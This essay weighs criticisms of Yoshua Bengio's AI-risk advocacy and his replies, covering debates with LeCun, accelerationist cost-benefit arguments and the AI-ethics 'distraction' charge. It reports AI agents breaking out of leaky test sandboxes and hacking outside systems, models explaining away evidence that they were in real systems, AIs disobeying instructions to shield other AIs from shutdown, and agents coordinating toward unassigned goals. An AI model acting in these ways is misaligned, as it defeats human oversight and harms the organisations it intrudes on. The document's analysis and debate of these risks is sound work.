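# Criticisms of Yoshua Bengio's AI risk advocacy and his replies

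## What Bengio argues, and the charge that his career contradicts it

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist who did much to create deep learning, the method behind most current AI. In deep learning, programs called neural networks learn from large amounts of data instead of following rules written by a programmer. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. The three had kept working on neural networks for decades while much of the field saw few practical uses for them. Bengio also worked on attention, a technique that led to the transformer, the design used in today's large language models. *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (CBS News, 2026) calls him the most cited living scientist.

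For most of that career he did not worry much about where the work was going. In 2012, according to University Affairs' *'We haven't yet had an AI Hiroshima'* (2024), he said that a mouse's brain was far more intelligent than any algorithm and that people should ask him again in ten years. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Bengio wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023) that he first looked for the chatbot's failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language impressed him more. He had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away; he now put it at 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. In spring 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. In July he warned the US Senate about the risks, and said in his *Written Testimony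 of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) that Hinton and LeCun had revised their estimates too.

He remains a professor at the Université de Montréal and an adviser to Mila, the AI institute he founded there. He has led the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that 30 countries commissioned on the model of the UN's climate panel. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that is trying to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system trained to estimate what is true rather than to please people, imitate them or reach goals.

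### The argument

Bengio makes the case at length in his July 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, and has since repeated it with newer evidence. His argument has five steps.

1. AI may come to surpass people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Bengio sees no scientific reason to place human beings at the top of the possible range. The danger could also start before AI matched every human skill. A system as good as the best AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies at once, all working on its successor.
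2. It may acquire goals nobody chose. The worry is about agents, AI systems that plan and act to reach goals, as opposed to systems that only answer questions. A model that learns by imitating human writing may take on human drives, self-preservation among them. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding actions that lead to wanted results, can also give rise to instrumental goals: goals, such as staying switched on, that are useful for reaching almost any other goal.
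3. No one can yet guarantee control. Loss of control means a situation in which AI systems pursue goals nobody chose and people cannot stop or correct them. Bengio does not claim to know that the companies' present safeguards will fail. His point is that nobody can show they will hold, and that advanced models can now tell when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence.
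4. The stakes are extreme. They include existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future.
5. So precaution is due. The precautionary principle is the rule that a possible catastrophe of unknown probability justifies protective action before there is proof. In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio compared the case to geoengineering: people hold back from tampering with the atmosphere because their models cannot tell them whether they would do good or harm.

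The argument works even if its first two steps are only plausible, which explains much of how Bengio debates. He puts the burden of proof on whoever says there is nothing to worry about. He also avoids giving a probability of catastrophe. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in spring 2026 for the podcast 80,000 Hours, recalled that Bengio had put it at 20% in 2023. Bengio declined to update the figure, saying that nobody has the data to calculate one and that even a 1% chance was too much for him. An opponent therefore has to show either that the danger is negligible or that the downsides of precaution outweigh its benefits. Accelerationists, who hold that AI should be developed as fast as possible and with little regulation, usually argue the second.

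Bengio has a second worry, which would remain even if engineers learned to make superintelligence do exactly what its owners want. A few people, a company or a government could use it to watch everyone, shape public opinion and build weapons no rival could counter. He told Wiblin that this outcome was probably even more likely than loss of control, and that a dictatorship with such tools would be much harder to remove than the fascist and Soviet ones were. To prevent this, he proposes a coalition of countries that agree to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate others.

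When Bengio gave that ranking, he said his reason was that he now sees a technical way to avoid loss of control. The ranking therefore depends on Scientist AI, and may well reverse if that approach disappoints.

### The 2019 remark

Critics can accuse Bengio of inconsistency on four grounds: he once dismissed the risk, he helped build what he now condemns, he is still building advanced AI, and he says both that control is slipping and that he knows how to keep it. Wiblin, who largely agrees with Bengio, raised the first with him directly, and Bengio has made the second criticism of himself. The other two aren't clearly attributable to a particular critic, but anyone can piece them together from his public statements.

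Wiblin asked about a remark Bengio had made to The New York Times. He first misremembered it as "completely delusional and fantastical", and Bengio rightly objected, since the printed word was "ridiculous". Bengio replied that the Terminator scenario *was* ridiculous, given the time travel, and that it did not resemble the real risk.

The original context does not support the part about time travel. In Dan Bilefsky's New York Times profile, *He Helped Create A.I. Now, He Worries About 'Killer Robots.'* (2019), Bengio dismissed the scenario of a machine with human emotions turning on its maker. He told Bilefsky that machines have no egos and that people who fear a revolt are "projecting our psychology into the machines". That is a claim about loss of control, or at least about one popular version of it. He did see danger in the people who would use the machines, and in the same profile he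 supported regulating AI and an international treaty against lethal autonomous weapons. He had said much the same in an interview excerpted in the blog post *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, where he worried more about misuse than about computers taking over. The blogger counted him, with LeCun and Andrew Ng, among the researchers sceptical of *imminent* extinction-level AI.

Six months after the profile, Bengio sounded different. LeCun had posted an article on Facebook arguing that nobody need fear the Terminator, and a long debate followed in the comments. *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio*, published by Parlons Futur, dates it to the end of September 2019. In the transcript, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Bengio acted as a kind of chairman. He pressed LeCun to answer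 the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argued that a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. Bengio agreed with LeCun that this was far from the Terminator films. But he thought AI might one day foil human attempts to give it harmless objectives, writing that "it seems hard to me to completely deny that possibility", and he wanted more research on the problem. He also raised, unprompted, the danger that AI would concentrate power in one person or organisation, so his second worry predates his conversion in 2023.

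The charge that Bengio dismissed the risk is about half right. By late 2019 he accepted that loss of control was possible, but he thought it was distant and did little about it.

Bengio usually explains his change of mind by saying that he misjudged the timing, but that does not cover a sharper reversal. In March 2019 he thought it a mistake to read human psychology into machines. He now thinks that machines acquire some of it in training, because they learn from what humans write. He told Wiblin about experiments in which AI systems disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AI systems from shutdown. He said such behaviour is hard to explain as a means to the system's own task but easy to explain as a human habit. This reversal looks like a response to evidence, since the experiments came later, but he would give a fuller account of his error if he included it.

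### Building what he condemns

Bengio admits fault for his own part in creating the technology. In 2019 he had told Bilefsky that you cannot blame the inventor of algebra for war. By August 2023 he was calling himself "wrong and short-sighted" for ignoring that the same research can serve good and bad ends. In TIME's profile of him that year, he compared the experience to thinking you had acted well all your life and then learning you had been building a bomb. The BBC reported in a headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work, but he says he never told anyone that.

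Bengio's practical answer is that regret does not settle what to do next. He told Fortune (2023) that it would have been better not to put so much carbon into the atmosphere, but that the question is what can be done now. This answer seems sufficient. His part in causing a danger is no evidence that the danger is unreal, and calling his life's work a possible catastrophe does not flatter him. But his career does not make him an authority on everything that follows. Knowing how neural networks learn helps somewhat in judging whether they can acquire unwanted goals, but much less in judging how governments will behave.

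The complaint that he is *still* building advanced AI is stronger. One defence is that he never asked for AI research to stop. He told WNYC Studios in 2023 that the pause letter was aimed only at the very powerful systems that worried its signers. This defends LawZero's present work well enough, since its first product is to be a guardrail, a separate check that estimates the harm an AI's proposed action could do and blocks it above a set threshold. It does not defend the whole plan. In his 2025 talk, the crucial word for Scientist AI was "non-agentic", and he warned that to build AI in our own image is to build competitors. A year later he told Wiblin that the programme would go on to build an agent, trained with about as much computing power as the leading models and possibly more capable than they are. He conceded that he could have explained this better.

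An agent of that kind would be one of the very powerful systems the letter was about, so Bengio has to argue that his, unlike the others, would come with strong mathematical assurances against deceiving or harming people on its own initiative. Building it would be consistent with his warnings if it had those assurances, but otherwise he would be adding another competitor to the race he deplores. His biography can't show whether the agent will have them.

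Bengio also worries that people will misuse AI. The assurances cover only what the AI does of its own accord, and he says explicitly that they do not prevent misuse. A highly capable and perfectly honest AI could therefore contribute to the disaster he considers the more likely of the two. He recognizes this, which is why he wants governments acting together, rather than any single company or state, to control such systems. But a laboratory may build one before a treaty is in place, and he cannot control which comes first.

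### "Losing control", with a solution in hand

The news agency AFP interviewed Bengio in September 2026, and The Korea Times published the story as *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). The headline is a little stronger than the quotation, in which he said there is a reason *companies* are saying that things are going too fast and "we're losing control". But he plainly agrees with them. Days earlier, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he had described recent incidents in which AI agents worked together "toward goals nobody had specified".

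In an open letter published in Transformer on 8 October 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio called the recent loss of control over AI agents concerning. A few paragraphs later he said he had "never been more confident" of a path to AI that stays under human control. These statements do not contradict each other, because the first is about agents that companies have already deployed and the second is about a design that no one has yet built at full scale.

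Two milder criticisms are fair. First, Bengio uses "loss of control" both for episodes in which agents escaped their limits and for the lasting condition his argument is about, and a reader can easily confuse the two. Second, his confidence varies with the setting. He repeatedly told Wiblin that there was no guarantee the research would succeed, but that it would be irrational not to try. The letter, which asks people to change jobs, is much more optimistic.

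### The appeal to laboratory staff

Bengio addressed the letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He wrote that "motivated reasoning" had led him to play down colleagues' warnings for years, because he could not face the idea that his work might do harm. He used to tell himself that the catastrophic risks, if real, were remote and that someone else would fix them in time. He then asked his readers whether they wanted to be part of an effort that might be pushing humanity towards the brink. He argued that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the aim of releasing the next model.

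He conceded that there are "real reasons to continue", above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public does. This is a large concession, because if the companies will build these systems anyway, as he expects, every safety researcher who leaves makes the remaining staff less careful on average. His case holds only if those who leave do more good elsewhere than their departure does harm, and he did not try to weigh the two. He was also open about his own interest in the answer, since the letter goes on to say that LawZero and groups like it are short of time and people.

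Some people who share Bengio's fears have chosen to stay at AI companies. The month before his letter, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that key staff members publicly endorsed the warning while remaining at the company. Their endorsements predate Bengio's letter and were not a reply to it, but they are a counterexample to any suggestion that insiders stay only because they have talked themselves out of seeing the danger. Bengio quoted Coxon's own explanation, which was that colleagues thought the race was happening regardless and that the best they could do was make their own part of it safe.

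### Explaining opponents by their psychology

Bengio has given largely the same account of his change of mind for three years. He had heard the arguments long before 2023. He had read Russell's book on the subject in draft, and had taught David Krueger, a student who took the danger very seriously. None of this moved him because, as he told Wiblin, he was "hiding behind the belief" that the problem was far in the future, and because people want to feel good about their work. He does not think money had much to do with it. He says he changed his mind out of concern for his children and for a grandchild who was then a toddler, an emotion he called "love, not fear" in the 2025 talk. In his view, reason alone is too weak to overcome an emotion that points the wrong way, and it takes another emotion to do so.

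Bengio also applies the theory to others. He says that staff at AI companies lean towards optimism because it lets them think well of their work, and that academics do the same. Wiblin admitted that he found such explanations tempting, but pointed out a "mirror discourse" in which sceptics say that people like him and Bengio have read too much science fiction, or want to believe that their safety work matters. Wiblin finds this unpersuasive and irritating, and did not see why the companies' staff should be more persuaded by similar claims about them. He had also noticed that many people with no financial stake in AI are just as unworried as those who have one, which makes self-interest a poor predictor of who is worried.

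Bengio agreed. He said the arguments have to be answered one at a time and that he and Wiblin might be wrong. He had written in 2023 that biases were most likely still affecting his own thinking. But the letter to laboratory staff five or six months later began by discussing motivated reasoning rather than the arguments.

A sceptic could press Bengio about his own psychology harder than Wiblin did. By his own account, emotion made him take the danger seriously when a decade of reading had not. The sceptic may fairly ask whether love for a grandchild makes a person see a danger clearly or makes any danger to the child seem large. Part of the reply is that neither the arguments nor his affection for his children was new in the winter of 2022–23, but a machine could now do things he had expected to wait decades for. He also says that once he was alarmed, he went looking for reassurance. He opened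 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, in June 2023, by saying that he would really like to be convinced there was no need to worry. This is his own testimony, but looking for reasons not to worry was the right thing to do.

His theory casts the most doubt on his confidence in Scientist AI. He now runs an organisation devoted to it, spends most of his time on it, and is more hopeful about it than he was a year ago. If people overrate the work they need to feel good about, he should expect that confidence to be inflated. He more or less acknowledges this, since he added when describing groupthink at the companies that he too wants to feel good about his work.

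### What the old mistake proves

Bengio was wrong for a long time on a question close to the centre of his expertise, even though he had the relevant books. That is a fair reason to discount his judgement when he offers it without support, whether about when AGI will arrive or how well his own design will work. His estimate moved from "decades to centuries" to "5 to 20 years" within a few months, which shows that he can change his mind but not that the second estimate is much better than the first.

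The *argument* is less vulnerable, because none of its five steps depends on Bengio's having been right before. Refuting the third, for instance, would require a method that demonstrably keeps a superintelligent system under control, and his past complacency has no bearing on whether such a method exists. If anything, his mistake slightly supports the fifth step, which depends on how uncertain everyone is. He was among the people best placed to foresee ChatGPT and did not, and he says that most of his colleagues did not either. Accelerationists could reply that experts who erred in one direction can err in the other, but that is another reason to think the future uncertain, which is all the fifth step requires.

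Bengio does sometimes argue from authority. In the 2024 essay he noted that the field's three most cited experts, including himself, had become worried. His record counts against him on that point, but a reader can reasonably set it aside and consider the rest of what he says.

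## The charge of alarmism from Yann LeCun and the accelerationists

Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award with Bengio and thinks the fear of human extinction from AI is overblown. He has criticised Bengio by name, but more often he criticises a position that Bengio shares with others. Lately his main target has been Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when the quarrel became public and now runs his own company, AMI Labs.

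Bengio and LeCun debated on stage on 22 June 2023 in the Munk Debates, a Canadian series. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion, according to the post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. The organisers' own page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), records a three-point swing and a win for LeCun's side, which leaves about 64% in agreement. The swing is weak evidence of who argued better, because Bengio's side started with twice as many people to lose. If 9% of the people on each side had changed their minds, the vote would have moved by the same three points. The online voting at the end also failed for some of the audience.

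According to *Munk AI debate*, a post by a writer who sides with Bengio, LeCun argued that there was no existential threat because engineers would deal with it, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to admit the threat so that engineers *would* deal with it. The post compares this to fire safety, where an outsider can say that fires rarely spread through cities but the fire chief shouldn't think that way. It also faults Bengio for nearly conceding that the worry makes sense only if superhuman AI is less than 20 years off, since anyone would call a meteor due in 2123 a threat.

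That October LeCun accused the heads of leading AI companies of "fear-mongering" on X. Bengio replied in Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023) that LeCun "doesn't know — nobody knows", and that it was dangerous to rule out catastrophe without strong evidence. Bengio added that LeCun expected human-level AI within a few years to a few decades, and said he completely agreed. So at that point they agreed almost entirely on the timeline but differed over its implications.

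### Whether machines would seek power

LeCun's oldest claim is that people who fear an AI takeover project human nature onto machines. In the 2019 Facebook debate, he argued that evolution gave social animals a drive to dominate and that intelligence alone does not produce one. Bengio held much the same view at the start of that year.

Bengio's current reply does not assume that an AI would enjoy power. In the 2024 essay he imagines an AI with a main goal, G, and a safety specification, S, written in ordinary language by its makers. If the AI can reach G while respecting every reasonable reading of S, there is no problem. If it can't easily do both, then in looking for a way to reach G it will also look for readings of S that permit what its makers meant to forbid, as corporate lawyers do with tax codes. This search is likely to turn up instrumental goals, such as staying switched on.

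This argument answers the charge of projection fairly well, because it is about optimisation and would apply to a system with no feelings. In his September 2026 post, Bengio says that when he writes that systems "seek" things, he is using shorthand, as one might say that a plant seeks sunlight. The argument leaves open how strongly a real system will pursue such subgoals, and whether its makers can write a better S. LeCun thinks he knows in outline how to build a human-level AI that stays subservient. *Munk AI debate* argues that his design would fail for technical reasons, and calls this probably the biggest source of its disagreement with him. That seems right, since most of Bengio's case for loss of control would no longer hold if LeCun's design worked.

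### What current systems can do

LeCun also thinks today's AI is too limited to be dangerous on this scale. On 12 October 2026 he told reporters in Seoul that AI taking over the world is science fiction and that current systems are not smart enough to control humanity. He said that outside mathematics and software they reproduce existing human knowledge, and that robots will need an entirely new kind of AI that can predict what to do next in the physical world. 박 (2026) reported the remarks for the South Korean news site iNews24 in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

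The exception for software is large, because the quickest route to superintelligence that Bengio describes runs through AI that does AI research, and much of that work is programming. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by "time horizon": the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR's original chart showed that length doubling every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the chart in November with much longer tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

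The same update also contains some evidence for LeCun's view. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reports. Ordinary work is also messier than a benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

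AI has still sped up AI research despite its weak judgement. METR studied this inside Anthropic in October 2026. Its central estimate, as Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution probably explains most of the gain. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

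LeCun is right that current systems have serious gaps, but his description of them is least accurate in the field that matters most to Bengio. Even a perfect description would not settle the argument. Bengio said in 2023 that the systems of the time were nowhere near posing an existential risk. He objects to people who talk as though capabilities will stay where they are, when laws and treaties take years or decades to put in place.

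### Safety as ordinary engineering

In Seoul, LeCun said that developing AI is safer than building jets if people set proper safety standards. He thinks progress comes gradually across many fields, so no AI with superpowers will suddenly appear and take charge.

LeCun may have conceded more with this proviso than he intended. Jets are safe partly because regulators can ground unsafe ones, and Bengio's essay cites the US aviation regulator as a model for AI. The two agree on the need for standards but disagree about whether engineers can learn from AI failures as aviation did, one crash at a time. Bengio doubts it, because the makers of a superintelligent system might not get many chances to close the loopholes it found. Gradual progress would help a good deal, since small failures, like several in the summer of 2026, would come before large ones.

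### Two explanations for the incidents of 2026

That summer, AI companies disclosed that agents under test had got into other organisations' real computer systems. The best-known case was in July, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes LeCun calling such incidents "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to hold them, were leaky and badly designed.

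Bengio blames both the imitation of human writing in training and the reinforcement learning that follows, which can reward behaviour that only looks good to the person or program judging it. Larger models trained for longer are better at finding actions that work, so he expects this misbehaviour to become more severe as capabilities grow. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, gives a formal version of this argument, in which training can teach a model to treat a rule as an obstacle if breaking it earns more reward on average than keeping it, even after penalties for getting caught.

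Both men hold the companies responsible, but they predict different things. If LeCun is right, better sandboxes should prevent such incidents. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents involving its Claude models. These were separate from the Hugging Face attack, so they are evidence for or against the two explanations only by analogy.

The four incidents support LeCun's position on prevention. Anthropic believes none of them would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. The models kept to the exercise throughout, and their instructions never specified which systems were off limits.

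But the claim that the models did "exactly what they've been asked" goes too far. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, and they tended to explain away good evidence that they did. When Anthropic reran parts of the worst case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls these two faults biased reasoning and recklessness. A better sandbox would have contained them without correcting them. A sandbox is also no help once a company sells an agent to work on the open internet, where safety depends on monitoring and the agent's behaviour.

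The evidence for Bengio's explanation is mixed. Anthropic found milder forms of biased reasoning during reinforcement learning, but they did not become more common as training went on, and it could not identify a single root cause. Extra training that rewards a model for respecting limits reduced the problem. In one simulated replication, the worst model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The lower rate fits poorly with a forecast of steadily worse behaviour, although Anthropic also judged the incidents more severe than anything it had reported before. Bengio's account of that summer includes coordination between agents and goals beyond the assigned task, but Anthropic found neither. Anthropic is judging its own products, and it has signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently.

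### Open models and who profits from alarm

LeCun's remaining claim is about the effect of the warnings. In October 2023 he wrote that if the fear-mongering succeeded, "a small number of companies will control AI". He told Geoffrey Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" those who wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open models. LeCun was accusing Bengio of naivety, without questioning his sincerity. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, made a similar charge that week against the big technology companies. Both men were describing regulatory capture, in which firms steer regulation so that it burdens their rivals.

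Much of the dispute is about model weights, the numbers a system learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the system and modify it. Bengio calls the question of whether to release them painful. He wrote in 2024 that releasing weights was plausibly still doing more good than harm, because it let academics study safety. He worried about later models, because a company can't recall or repair weights once they are out, and users can strip away the safeguards. Some reply that good people's AIs would outnumber bad people's, but he answers that this may not help if attack is easier than defence. He also asks who should decide when release has become too dangerous, "CEOs of companies or democratically chosen governments", and thinks the answer is obvious.

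LeCun argues that the government will listen too closely to the largest companies. Bengio shares this fear. He told Business Insider that concentration of power was the second-biggest problem after existential risk, and that regulators should hear independent voices. He would also require companies to give outside groups a share in their governance and trusted researchers controlled access to their code. These proposals don't specify where a regulator should draw the line. Bengio also says that the technology lobby has defeated or watered down legislation in many countries, which suggests that the industry doesn't want regulation as a weapon. But a firm can fight rules that bind it while welcoming rules that bind only its rivals. LeCun had an interest as well, since his employer, Meta, was then the best-known American company releasing its models' weights.

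By 2026 the accusation had shifted from business strategy to ideology and money. LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement much concerned with AI risk. He pointed out that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation aligned with the movement.

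The connections are real. Karnofsky also sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, and several of Anthropic's founders have attended the movement's events. Dario Amodei denies being an adherent, and Anthropic says its staff hold a range of views. But the connections show at most that like-minded people hire and fund one another, which they would do whether they were right or wrong. LeCun also weakened the commercial version of the charge by calling the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". A company might accept bad publicity in exchange for helpful regulation, but critics would have to show that a company had done so. Bengio runs a non-profit, and donors who fear AI are more likely to support it. That is a reason to check his claims, but it doesn't explain well why he makes them, since he was already warning about AI two years before he founded the non-profit.

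### What delay would cost

Accelerationists can grant that AI is dangerous and still argue that slowing down is worse. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, is the most prominent opponent of the warnings. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) calls him "the biggest foil to AI doomerism" in its headline. Michael Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, is more of a sceptic than an accelerationist, but he also worries about slowing technological development. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that talk of superintelligence belongs to science fiction and does great harm to technological development and to young people when it dominates public debate. He was discussing Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, not Bengio.

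In a 2024 essay, Bengio answers the accelerationists without naming any of them. He accepts that the benefits of AI could be enormous, but says that a breakthrough that doubled life expectancy would not be worth a risk of everyone dying or losing their freedom. He would rather find the cure for cancer a bit later. He also says that many people who argue for speed stand to profit from it, which may be true but does not rebut their argument.

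Delay is worthwhile if the fall in the probability of catastrophe, multiplied by the loss, exceeds the benefits forgone. In an illustrative example with invented numbers, a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, and delay would lead to 10 million deaths that faster medical progress could have prevented.

| Chance of catastrophe without and with delay | Expected lives saved by lower risk | Lives lost by waiting | Does delay pay? |
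|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, falling to 4% | 80 million | 10 million | Yes |
| 5%, falling to 4.9% | 8 million | 10 million | No |
| 0.01%, falling to zero | 0.8 million | 10 million | No |
| 5%, falling to 4% | 80 million | 100 million | No |
| 5%, *rising* to 6% | minus 80 million | 10 million | No |

With the original figure of 10 million lives lost, delay needs to lower the risk by only an eighth of a percentage point to break even. The first two rows start from the same 5% risk but come out differently because the result depends on how much the delay reduces that risk. Bengio spends much more effort showing that the risk is large than showing that a given pause would reduce it. A pause would reduce it only if people used the time to learn how to control the systems, which is why he always pairs slowing down with investment in safety research.

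The last objection is that if the West slows down, China could take the lead and be less careful, so delay could raise the risk. Bengio calls this "a tragic dilemma" and says he prefers democracies to autocracies. He answers that an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger both countries, so both governments have a reason to invest in safety and agree on limits. But a treaty would also require each side to check that the other is complying, which is difficult because software is easy to hide. He suggests building controls into the advanced chips that training requires, which only a few companies can make. He concedes that this could fail if someone found a way to train powerful systems with far less computing power. He also fears that governments will give more weight to a rival's supremacy, which is a familiar threat, than to loss of control, which sounds speculative. His reply makes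 a good case for seeking an agreement, but it doesn't show that the West could safely slow down alone.

Critics also object that Bengio's argument is a Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that an infinite reward justifies belief in God however small the chance that God exists, and critics say that Bengio's argument similarly uses the enormous loss from extinction to outweigh a tiny probability. Bengio replies that the probabilities are not tiny. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%. His argument also doesn't depend on an infinite loss, since many lesser disasters would be unacceptable too.

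The reply defeats the wager if the 5% is anywhere near right. Bengio trusts the figure only "to some extent", about as much as he trusts economists' long-range predictions, and he does not think it is enough to drive policy by itself. The researchers gave it three years ago, before the incidents of 2026 and most of the progress that METR has measured, so it can't show what they believe now. It is also a median, so half of those who answered put the chance at 5% or lower, some perhaps low enough to fall in the table's third row.

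Bengio's standard is stricter than this reasoning supports. He wrote in 2024 that extinction deserves special attention, if only to make sure that its probability is "infinitesimal", and he has since said that even 1% is too much for him. But if the loss is finite and delay leads to deaths, at some point a further reduction in risk no longer justifies the delay. In the example, that happens once less than an eighth of a percentage point of risk is left to remove. He could lower that threshold by counting all the people who would never be born, but making the loss larger brings his argument closer to the wager he rejects.

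A rule that no level of risk is acceptable therefore fails as cost-benefit analysis. Bengio has a better defence of caution in the same essay, where he compares AI companies to fossil-fuel companies that leave everyone else to bear the harm from their risks. People routinely accept dangers for themselves that they would not let a stranger impose on them. On that view, a 1% chance of extinction could be unacceptable even if the expected benefits outweighed the expected harms, because the companies taking the risk have not asked for anyone else's consent. An accelerationist can answer that delay is also imposed without consent on patients who would die waiting for a cure.

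## The charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Researchers in AI ethics, who study the harm that automated systems already do, object that warnings about extinction come at the expense of the people suffering that harm. They claim that talk of extinction takes attention, money and legislative time away from discrimination, surveillance and labour abuses. They also claim that it helps AI companies by exaggerating what their products can do, and that it shifts blame from those companies to imagined machines. Someone could accept any one of these claims without the others. Bengio's published reply mostly addresses the claim about attention.

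### Attention, money and legislative time

The dispute became public in spring 2023, after Bengio signed the pause letter. The letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, nicknamed "Stochastic Parrots" for its image of a program that strings words together without understanding them. Four of the paper's authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, protested within days. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they wrote that the harms of "so-called AI" are already here and follow from the acts of the people and corporations that deploy it. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. (DAIR is the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded.)

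They agreed with part of the letter, including its call for watermarks to help people tell synthetic media from real. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes their complaint that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed such proposals. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell called it "a privilege that some of us don't have" to ignore the harm that AI is already doing.

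In May 2023, more than 350 researchers and executives, led by Bengio and Hinton, signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, responded in Scientific American with *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed harms that AI already causes, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by software that manages workers, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. They argued that research from corporate laboratories misdirects regulators towards "imaginary scenarios", and they dismissed AI companies' voluntary commitments to President Biden as toothless. They named Sam Altman of OpenAI but not Bengio.

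The editors of *Nature* made the same charge in 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how the public assesses risk, quotes their advice to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus repeated the charge after Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, warned on television that humanity might not survive another five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he wrote that AI is already doing harm and that constant attention to fantasies about the end of the world has made things worse.

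### Warnings as advertising

Bender and Hanna also said that the warnings make the product seem better than it is. In their 2023 article they compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that give a stock answer to any question, and denied that the models can reason. They returned to the subject in their 2025 book, *The AI Con*. In May 2026 Bender told the BBC that companies' alarming announcements were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her adding that the companies want people to look away from environmental destruction and exploited labour.

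Most of the recent attacks of this kind target people who sell AI. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru said that Elon Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei market faulty systems as "all-knowing" while lobbying to police themselves to avoid liability under existing laws. Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their work deserves unprecedented investment. After Anthropic said in June 2026 that the world should have the option to pause, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in Bengio's own city, called such announcements a way to "manufacture public trust".

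This does not describe Bengio's motives well. He sells no AI product, and he asks for outside regulators, whereas Gebru says those she criticizes want to regulate themselves. As a respected scientist who vouches for the power of other people's AI products, he could still be helping to sell them without meaning to.

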